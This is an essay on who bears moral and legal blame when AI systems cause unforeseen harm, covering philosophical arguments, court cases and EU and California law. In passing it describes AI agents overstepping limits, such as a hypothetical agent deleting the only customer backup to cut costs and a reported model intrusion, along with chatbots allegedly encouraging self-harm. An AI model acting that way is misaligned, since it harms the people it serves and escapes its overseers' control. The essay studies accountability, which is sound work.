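Aristotle excused people who acted under force or out of ignorance, and philosophers still build on these two excuses. To deserve blame for a harm, a person must have had enough *control* over what happened and enough *knowledge* of what they were doing. We don't blame a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, or a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle. When a trained AI system does something unexpected, its makers and users can often offer both excuses.

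### Matthias: nobody controls what a machine learns

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He observed that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

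No manual can describe what a machine will learn. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. In a more worrying example, a robotic pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

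The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and its surroundings, and nobody can read off in advance what it has learned.
3. Some of its behaviour is therefore beyond the prediction and control of everyone who made or used it.
4. Nobody can fairly take the blame for that behaviour.

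Matthias didn't expect better engineering to solve this problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. Society already absorbs some losses that are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to reach it. Learning machines would make such cases increasingly common.

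Today's chatbots fit the argument less well than the lift does in one respect, because most do not retrain themselves during use, so a developer can test the same model that the public will get. But step 2 still applies, because developers understand little of what goes on inside their models. Most critics of the argument dispute step 1.

### Sparrow: whom would we put on trial?

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a parallel case about weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The AI flying it does this without malfunctioning, perhaps because it has calculated that prisoners would be too expensive to guard. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

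The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft learns from experience, it can also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its decision. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young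 to answer for what they do.

Sparrow argues that somebody must be able to answer for each death in war, because anything less means treating the enemy "like vermin". He concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons if nobody can answer for what they do. He does not extend this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he considers close enough to artillery.

The step about the officer is the weakest in the argument. Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. An officer who can't choose an autonomous aircraft's targets can still choose whether it takes off, where it flies and how many bombs it carries.

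### Ignorance can be somebody's fault

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the American philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. His ignorance during the treatment doesn't excuse him. We still blame him, because he should have read the journal and could easily have done so.

In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it may cover most of the AI harms that people call unforeseen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road if she knows that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, even if she didn't foresee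 the particular crash.

By this standard, the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed would have a weak excuse if their work did harm, because they left it to others to look for unintended consequences.

However, this reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose two teams release models with the same hidden fault, which no reasonable test would have revealed. One team tested carefully and the other didn't test at all. The second team deserves criticism for not testing, but it seems odd to blame it for the harm the fault causes as well, since testing would have made no difference. To blame a team for the harm, we need some reason to think reasonable testing would have found the fault.

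People can also be unaware that they have a duty to check. If a PhD student didn't know that checking was her job, we have to trace responsibility back another step, perhaps to the people who trained her, and each step weakens the connection with the harm.

Developers aren't to blame for every accident just because everyone now knows AI is unpredictable. If they were, they would be to blame even for accidents with systems that do far more good than harm. Knowing that something may go wrong makes people culpable only if the risk wasn't worth taking, or if they did too little to reduce it. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms, which are distressing but less dangerous than missed cancers. If the clinics know this, a false alarm doesn't show that anyone did wrong.

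### Signing for the consequences in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he overlooked someone who could be held responsible. A president or general could agree beforehand, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Similarly, a ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' misconduct even if she did nothing to cause it.

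Champagne and Tonkens consider the arrangement fair because the general consents freely and gets the prestige of high office in return. The arrangement should also discourage recklessness, since few people would sign for a weapon they didn't trust. If nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't use the weapon.

Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a general sign to accept blame in advance works well as a test of confidence, and a university could easily copy it by having a named professor sign for each model it releases. It is less convincing as an account of blame. People deserve blame for what they did wrong, and a signature can't turn careful conduct into wrongdoing. If the general was careless, we can blame her without the signature. If she took every reasonable precaution and the risk was worth taking, punishing her looks like scapegoating, even though she agreed to it. Champagne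 and Tonkens concede that their proposal has something in common with scapegoating, but they think consent makes it fair. By signing, she can more plausibly take on a duty to explain, apologise and pay compensation.

In the article *AI and Responsibility*, published online in 2024, Kiener argues that people can owe an explanation even if they never signed anything and did nothing wrong. It is enough that they caused the harm and had a prior duty to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. He owes them an account of what happened and the assurance that he took care and that their child mattered.

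Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI. Engineers wrote the lorry's software, testers looked for weaknesses, compliance officers checked it against the regulations, designers decided which alerts a user would see, and the user relied on their work. Many of these people may meet both conditions, so Kiener sees an *abundance* of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap. That leaves the practical problem of how to deal with so many responsible people.

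Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine moral responsibility, and offers it as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's but doesn't claim to have proved it. It is a persuasive account of what people owe each other after an honest accident, but it requires little of each person. "I did my best, but I failed" can be a sufficient answer, and a family could hear that from 15 contributors without anyone accepting blame or paying for anything.

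### Is there a gap at all?

*Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we intuitively think we should assign. We can therefore close a gap either by finding more responsibility to assign or by deciding that we wanted to assign too much.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard pointed out that holding people responsible includes several practices, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing sanctions. If AI makes one of these unsuitable, the others remain, and people can adapt them to new technology. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers have nothing to answer for. But it won't satisfy a bereaved family who want to know whether anyone deserves blame, because the developer's explanation doesn't settle that.

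Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 article Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, thought it was too demanding to expect that someone will always be to blame. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argued that we could accept the same for AI if engineers make the risk as low as technically feasible and no one bears an unfair share of it.

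Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable but object that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable precaution with AI. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but if AI experts set their own standard, they may honestly conclude after each accident that they did all anyone could expect. Medicine had this problem too, and courts have become less willing to rely on doctors' opinion alone to decide what counts as malpractice. The comparison with bridges may become more convincing once outsiders have helped set standards for AI.

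### Four gaps, with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run together four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Ensure that somebody understands the system's limits and has the power to act on them |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis | Teach doctors how the tool works and what their own part in the decision is |
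| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A welfare agency that relies on a contractor's secret software | Keep officials, as well as contractors, able to explain the decisions |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties, and the will to fulfil them | A manager who thinks users' privacy is not her concern | Give people the training, time and motivation to prevent harm |

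One remedy rarely fixes all four problems. A tool that explains an AI's decisions might help the doctor, but if only a few specialists can use it, and only after a crash, it can't help anyone prevent the crash. Compensation gets money to victims, but a rich company may pay it without changing its behaviour.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a broader approach called *meaningful human control*. The people and machines in a system should together respond to the reasons that matter, such as a pedestrian's safety. For each important action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system should understand what it can and can't do, and know that they may have to answer for it. Nobody has to predict every action, but organisations have to give that person real authority, because otherwise they could be blamed for a danger they understood but had no power to stop.

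### Gaps worth keeping

The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should welcome some responsibility gaps, because if a machine makes a tragic choice, nobody has to feel guilty for making it. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, for example, whoever chooses will do one of them a terrible wrong and may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was the best one available.

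Letting a machine choose may be kind to doctors, but people still have to decide what it should aim for, and a doctor who uses it has chosen to do so. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, describes a similar dilemma in war. A commander who lets a machine decide whom to kill may be giving up responsibility, but one who rejects an AI system that would spare civilians accepts avoidable harm. If neither commander is innocent, delegating a decision can make guilt easier to bear, but the guilt is still deserved.

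Another argument for tolerating responsibility gaps is that human decisions leave them too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake has often committed no crime, so autonomous weapons should worry us only if they make the gap larger. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the existing gap isn't inevitable, and that nobody can cleanly compare the gap left by soldiers with the one left by autonomous weapons. The first point seems stronger, because if armies hold too few soldiers to account, that doesn't justify holding even fewer people to account for machines.

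Danaher's argument also applies only to choices in which every option is terrible. Most unforeseen harms come from products that somebody could have tested more, released later or not released at all.

### How blame gets lost, and who ends up with it

Even when someone does deserve blame, others may never find out who it is. The American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons for this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), long before chatbots:

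- *Many hands*: so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the result.
- *Bugs*: people regard faults as an inevitable part of software, and so as nobody's fault.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: staff blame the machine for decisions that people made.
- *Ownership without liability*: companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

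All four are easy to find in AI. Developers talk about "hallucinations" as if they were unavoidable, and the licences of many open-weight models disclaim responsibility for what the models do. The problem of many hands may be the hardest to deal with. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car whose driver relies on a manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning company, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility for what went wrong.

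A person's responsibility does not necessarily shrink because many others were involved. If five engineers all know about a dangerous fault and any of them could stop the release, each is to blame for staying silent, and none can claim only a fifth of the blame. A gap in responsibility can arise when each person made a small, reasonable decision and only the combination was dangerous. In that case, somebody should have had the job of examining the combination, and we can ask who failed to assign it.

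When nobody is obviously to blame for an accident, people often blame the person closest to it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone blamed in this way a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The accidents she studied include the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. In these accidents, human operators took much of the blame although they had only limited control over automated systems, and this protected the systems' reputation.

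In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control that focused on the operator in the driver's seat. She bore some blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had decided to test the car on public roads and to rely on one person to stay alert while it drove itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite Danaher's earlier warning that people who can't find a proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. So even if a responsibility gap is real, people may still blame somebody, quite possibly the person with the least power.

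### What share falls to the researcher?

Researchers are usually far removed from accidents involving their work. For example, a researcher publishes a training method, a company uses it to build a product, and the product hurts someone the researcher has never heard of.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) divide responsibility for a risk by asking who decides about it, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A robotaxi's passengers chose to get in, and they share the risks of the ride as well as its benefits. Pedestrians are exposed to the same car without having chosen anything. The company decides how the car drives and makes money from it. Because the passengers and pedestrians depend on the company's decisions, it owes it to them to try to reduce the risk beforehand and to explain what happened if someone gets hurt.

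Douglas and colleagues distinguish having to explain an outcome from being to blame for it. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the developer must account for what happened. It deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and failed to use an effective way of reducing the risk.

Judged by these questions, a researcher who publishes a training method has a small but real share of the responsibility. She decided to publish and gains from every citation, while the risks fall on others. But the company made the later decisions about testing, customers and price. Her share grows if she knew something the company could not easily find out, such as a dangerous side effect she saw in her own experiments. It also grows if the harm is closely related to the method's purpose. Someone who invents a slightly faster way to train any model contributes to good and bad products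 alike, and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for all of them. Quinn's tool for linking anonymous records is different, because identifying people is an obvious use of it.

Researchers can see technical dangers that the public can't, so society reasonably expects them to make more of an effort to look for them. Just saying that they didn't foresee a problem is not an excuse, since outsiders often can't check and the researchers may never have tried. But one programmer working on part of a recommendation system probably can't foresee its effect on a country's politics, while a profession that pooled its members' knowledge might. So it makes sense to give some of the duty to look for dangers to research fields and companies, which can pay for studies that no individual could carry out.

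The duty continues after release. Twitter commissioned an analysis of millions of tweets and published the finding that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Publishing that result was responsible whether or not anyone had predicted it. An author who hears of a serious problem with her method can likewise take an afternoon to add a warning to the paper.

### AI agents

Matthias discussed software agents in 2004, using a program that indexed the internet as his main example. He noted that an agent works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later and can't step in. Anthropic's late discovery of the fourth intrusion by one of its models fits his description well.

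Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to cut the company's spending on data storage, and the agent deletes the only backup of its customers' records. The manager chose the goal but not the method. The developer built an agent that can choose methods but had never heard of this company, so neither of them decided to delete the backup.

Still, somebody gave the agent permission to delete files. Even if people can't predict an agent's behaviour, they can limit what it is able to do, for instance by withholding passwords, capping its spending or keeping backups out of its reach. I.T. departments have long done this with human employees, whose behaviour is not fully predictable either. It often makes sense to ask who set the agent's permissions and whether they knew enough to set them well. The developer may share the blame if it knew that its agents tended to take such shortcuts and didn't tell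 customers.

Requiring a person to approve each step is a less reliable solution. Sparrow expected the speed of combat to push human supervisors out of the decision, and offices have a milder version of the same problem. An employee who has to approve 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each, so she will approve nearly everything. When one of those actions deletes a backup, her name will be on the approval, which makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

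### One eviction case, several verdicts

The differences between these views are easier to see in a single case, that of the university team and its letter-writing model. A housing charity turned the model into a chatbot, which told parents to stop paying rent, and three families lost their homes as a result. Suppose a volunteer was meant to read each answer before it went out. She had no legal training and had 300 answers to read in a four-hour shift, or 48 seconds for each. Suppose also that ten trial conversations with parents would have revealed the fault, but the team had tested the model only on letters and the charity had tested nothing.

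| View | Who is responsible? | For what? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines leave a gap | Nobody for the advice; possibly the team for its release | Failing to warn users that the model might behave unpredictably |
| Ignorance can be culpable | The charity, and to a lesser degree the team | Not trying the model on likely users |
| Someone must sign in advance | Nobody signed | The charity should not have launched the chatbot |
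| People can owe answers without fault | The team, the charity and perhaps the volunteer | Explaining to the families what happened |
| There are four gaps | Mainly the people in charge at both organisations | Not making sure that anyone understood the chatbot and could stop it |
| Some gaps are welcome | As for culpable ignorance | No tragic choice forced anyone to use the chatbot |

The most convincing verdict here rests on culpable ignorance. The charity put the model to a new use with vulnerable people without spending even an hour trying it out. The team has a partial excuse because it released a tool for writing letters, but a chatbot for tenants was an obvious next use, and the team could have warned against it. The volunteer deserves the least blame, even though she is the person the families are most likely to have dealt with, because she couldn't have checked the law in 48 seconds.

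The case is different if the fault appears only when a parent mentions a child and also quotes a particular phrase from an old tenancy agreement, so that no reasonable amount of testing would have found it. The charity and the team tested the chatbot carefully, warned its users and withdrew it within a day of the first complaint. Nobody is culpable for the evictions, so Matthias's gap is real here, though much narrower than he feared. Champagne and Tonkens would still blame whoever had signed for the chatbot, which now seems unfair. Kiener would still have the team and the charity explain themselves to the families, which seems right. Simpson and Müller would regard the evictions as a misfortune, like the collapse of a well-built bridge, though the families would still owe the rent.

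## Where does the law draw the line for unforeseen behaviour?

Unlike a philosopher who concludes that nobody is to blame for an eviction, a judge who finds nobody liable also decides that the family bears the loss. The law therefore needs default rules for harm that no one foresaw. Under *negligence*, people pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. Under *strict liability*, they pay even if nobody can prove that they did anything wrong. Most legal systems use both, for different kinds of case.

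### The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not its exact course

Negligence depends on foreseeability because nobody can guard against a danger that no careful person would have thought of. But a victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the accident in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took a lamp into the tent. It fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords found for the boy even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

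A year later the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner* the other way. A factory worker had knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten liquid. The heat made the cover react, which no one at the time knew would happen, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and awarded the injured man nothing.

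Both victims suffered burns, so a judge who described the harm simply as "burns" could have found both accidents foreseeable. The same difficulty arises in AI cases, as it did in Quinn's and the evicted families', and judges have no formula for choosing a description.

*Doughty* also shows how quickly defendants can lose the excuse that a harm was unforeseeable. Any employer who read about the accident knew what such covers could do, so the next victim would have had a much better case. Emergent misalignment has now been reported too, so developers can no longer call it unforeseeable.

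### Learned Hand's formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. When the dispute reached the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, as *United States v. Carroll Towing*, he used algebra to explain when such an absence is negligent. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *p* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss, then people should take the precaution when

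*B* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a company could spend *B* = $50,000 on extra tests of a medical chatbot to prevent an accident that would cost its victims *L* = $10 million. Skipping the tests is negligent if the expected loss is more than $50,000, which means the probability of the accident, *p*, is above 0.5%. If *p* is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10,000, so the company is not negligent. It would be negligent if *p* were 1%, because the expected loss would be $100,000.

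This assumes that the tests would remove the whole risk. If they only halved a risk of 1%, they would prevent $50,000 of expected loss, which is no more than they cost, so the company could skip them.

One precaution can reduce many risks. If a system has 30 possible faults, each with a 0.02% chance of causing a $10 million loss, then each fault adds $2,000 to the expected loss. Preventing any one of them would not justify spending $50,000, but a $50,000 staged release that caught all 30 would prevent $60,000 of expected loss. Negligence law can therefore require general precautions against risks nobody has listed, provided that a careful developer would know that faults of roughly this kind occur.

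### What if nobody has estimated *p*?

A developer can't escape liability by never making an estimate, because the relevant probability is the one a reasonable person in its position would have used. But experts may not agree on a figure for a new kind of AI. One might honestly put *p* at 0.1% and another at 1%, and in the example above that difference decides the case.

Hand's formula also applies to a decision not to investigate a risk. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot is a bad one, with *p* = 1%, and a 90% chance that it is a good one, with *p* = 0.1%. The average risk is 0.19%, or $19,000 of expected loss, which doesn't justify the $50,000 precaution. But a quick check could show which chatbot the company has. There is a 10% chance that the check would lead the company to spend $50,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected loss, a net gain of $50,000. The check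 is therefore worth up to 10% × $50,000 = $5,000, and skipping one that costs less would be negligent.

The 10% is also a guess, so the same problem applies to it. Still, a check that takes very little effort is worthwhile under almost any plausible guess. The ten trial conversations that would have revealed the fault in the housing charity's chatbot might have taken a volunteer an hour.

Jurors rarely make such calculations. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but jurors already know that the accident happened, which makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand. This hindsight helps victims but is hard on developers who took a sensible risk that ended in harm.

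In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the American lawyer Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework for the harm AI agents could still cause outsiders when developers take reasonable care. A developer could satisfy Hand's formula and still leave outsiders to pay for every accident that was too expensive to prevent.

### Tesla and a driver who dropped his phone

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

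Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of their injuries. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that in three months Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he ignored its warnings. Each time, he could turn it back on by shifting the car into park and then drive. He was also using it on a road with a stop sign, against Tesla's instructions.

Florida's law on defective products covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and there was plenty of evidence that Tesla could have foreseen this one. A pretrial order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists earlier warnings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The board had called steering-wheel pressure a "poor surrogate" for a driver's attention. It had also recommended that Tesla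 limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and a Tesla expert admitted that the company could have imposed such a limit at the time. The judge added that a product can be defective even if it meets industry standards, which are only evidence of safety. This matters for AI because its standards are new and companies largely wrote them.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the appeal, arguing among other things that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

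The jury's decision is weak evidence of how courts would treat a failure nobody foresaw, because distracted drivers had already crashed while using Autopilot. But it shows that a maker can still be responsible when a user's misconduct contributes to a crash, if the maker could have expected that misconduct.

### Chatbots and the "zone of risk"

The May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to the problem of unforeseen behaviour. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI. The company argued that it owed him no legal duty. The federal judge disagreed, relying on a Florida rule that people have a duty of care whenever their conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others and they can control that risk. Under this rule, Garcia didn't have to show at that stage that anyone could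 have predicted what a character would say to her son. It was enough that she had alleged the defendants knew the general dangers of such chatbots.

The judge also allowed claims about defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but separated these from complaints about the ideas the characters expressed. She was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. The company settled, so no jury tested the allegations.

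In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits and thought that either early victories might give plaintiffs false hope or their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". More lawsuits have followed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI alone faced over 20, and Florida had become the first US state to sue it.

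In one of these disputes, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The strength of this argument again depends on how specifically the event is described. OpenAI could easily foresee that some user would talk to ChatGPT before committing a crime, but perhaps not that this one would. A court that applied the "zone of risk" rule broadly might find that the general danger created a duty, though the woman would still have to prove that OpenAI breached it and so contributed to the attack.

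### California: no blaming the machine

Matthias argued that a learning machine's behaviour can be beyond everyone's control. In California, a defendant can no longer use that argument as a complete defence. AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include systems with any level of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs, which would cover a chatbot, a self-driving car and Matthias's office lift.

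Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, wanted to ensure accountability as AI changes. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), she cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm".

AB 316 does not introduce strict liability. California's ordinary negligence rule still applies, and the California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which arguments remain. A defendant can still offer evidence that

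- its AI did not cause the harm
- nobody could have foreseen the harm
- somebody else was wholly or partly at fault.

Under AB 316, the company whose AI agent deleted the only backup of its customers' records can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to do this on its own. It can still argue that no careful business would have expected an agent told to cut storage costs to do such a thing. The two arguments rest on much the same evidence, so judges will have to decide when a claim that the behaviour was unpredictable is really the banned defence. AB 316 also leaves open how the agent's developer and its user should divide the damages.

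Its practical effect may be small, since defendants can still win if the harm was unforeseeable. It is mainly useful for directing attention to what people did, such as giving the agent permission to delete files.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to go further and hold makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable.

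### Europe: liability without fault

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that software, including AI, is a product. The new rules apply to products marketed on or after 9 December 2026, and products marketed before then stay under the old rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made this start date one day earlier than originally published.

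A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and lost or corrupted private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures people, but not if it causes them to lose money. The three evicted families would probably get nothing under the directive, because unpaid rent and a lost tenancy are financial losses. They would have to rely on national negligence law, under which courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial harm.

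The directive also gives university researchers some protection, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a researcher's open-source model into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects. This puts the cost on the company that earns money from the product and can test the finished version, but it gives the researchers no legal incentive to make the model safer.

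Small software businesses get no general exemption from the directive. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger who builds his own app with an AI coding tool, argues that it matters more to firms like his than the EU's better-known AI Act does. He also notes that victims will no longer have to pay for the first €500 of property damage themselves.

### Systems that learn, and makers that stop updating them

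For unforeseen behaviour, the most important passage is in the directive's preamble. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after it is sold. Where Matthias's lift caused a gap in responsibility, European law would treat its capacity to surprise people as part of what the manufacturer sold. (The executive would still recover nothing, because all he lost was money.)

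Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A company that runs its model on its own servers will struggle to argue that it has given up control. Liability usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The ethics codes from JSAI, ACM and Norway set no comparable limit.

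Victims of AI often cannot see how the system worked, so the directive also makes their case easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can then try to prove the opposite, but a developer that can't explain its own model is badly placed to do so, and the model's opacity therefore weakens its defence.

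### The development-risk defence

Companies kept an important defence for unforeseen behaviour. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it.

The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge anywhere. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice added that this knowledge must have been accessible. One of the court's advisers said, for example, that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to have read a study by a researcher in Manchuria that was published only in Chinese in a local journal. AI can now search and translate such journals in minutes, so few published results are inaccessible to a software company.

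EU countries may partly opt out of this defence. They can keep existing laws that make producers pay even for undiscoverable defects and, under certain conditions, add new ones for specific types of product. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the international law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. People hurt by the same app could therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

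All 27 countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most were late. By about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven had taken only first steps, and five showed no public sign of progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country adopts the directive, victims there generally cannot sue a private company directly under it.

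### The AI Liability Directive that never came

The Product Liability Directive does not cover most financial losses or harms such as discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier. Victims would still have had to establish fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

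In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak as saying that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. This doesn't answer van Sparrentak's objection, because the AI Act mostly covers what companies must do before and during use, and a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate the people harmed. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

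### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" and the research exemption

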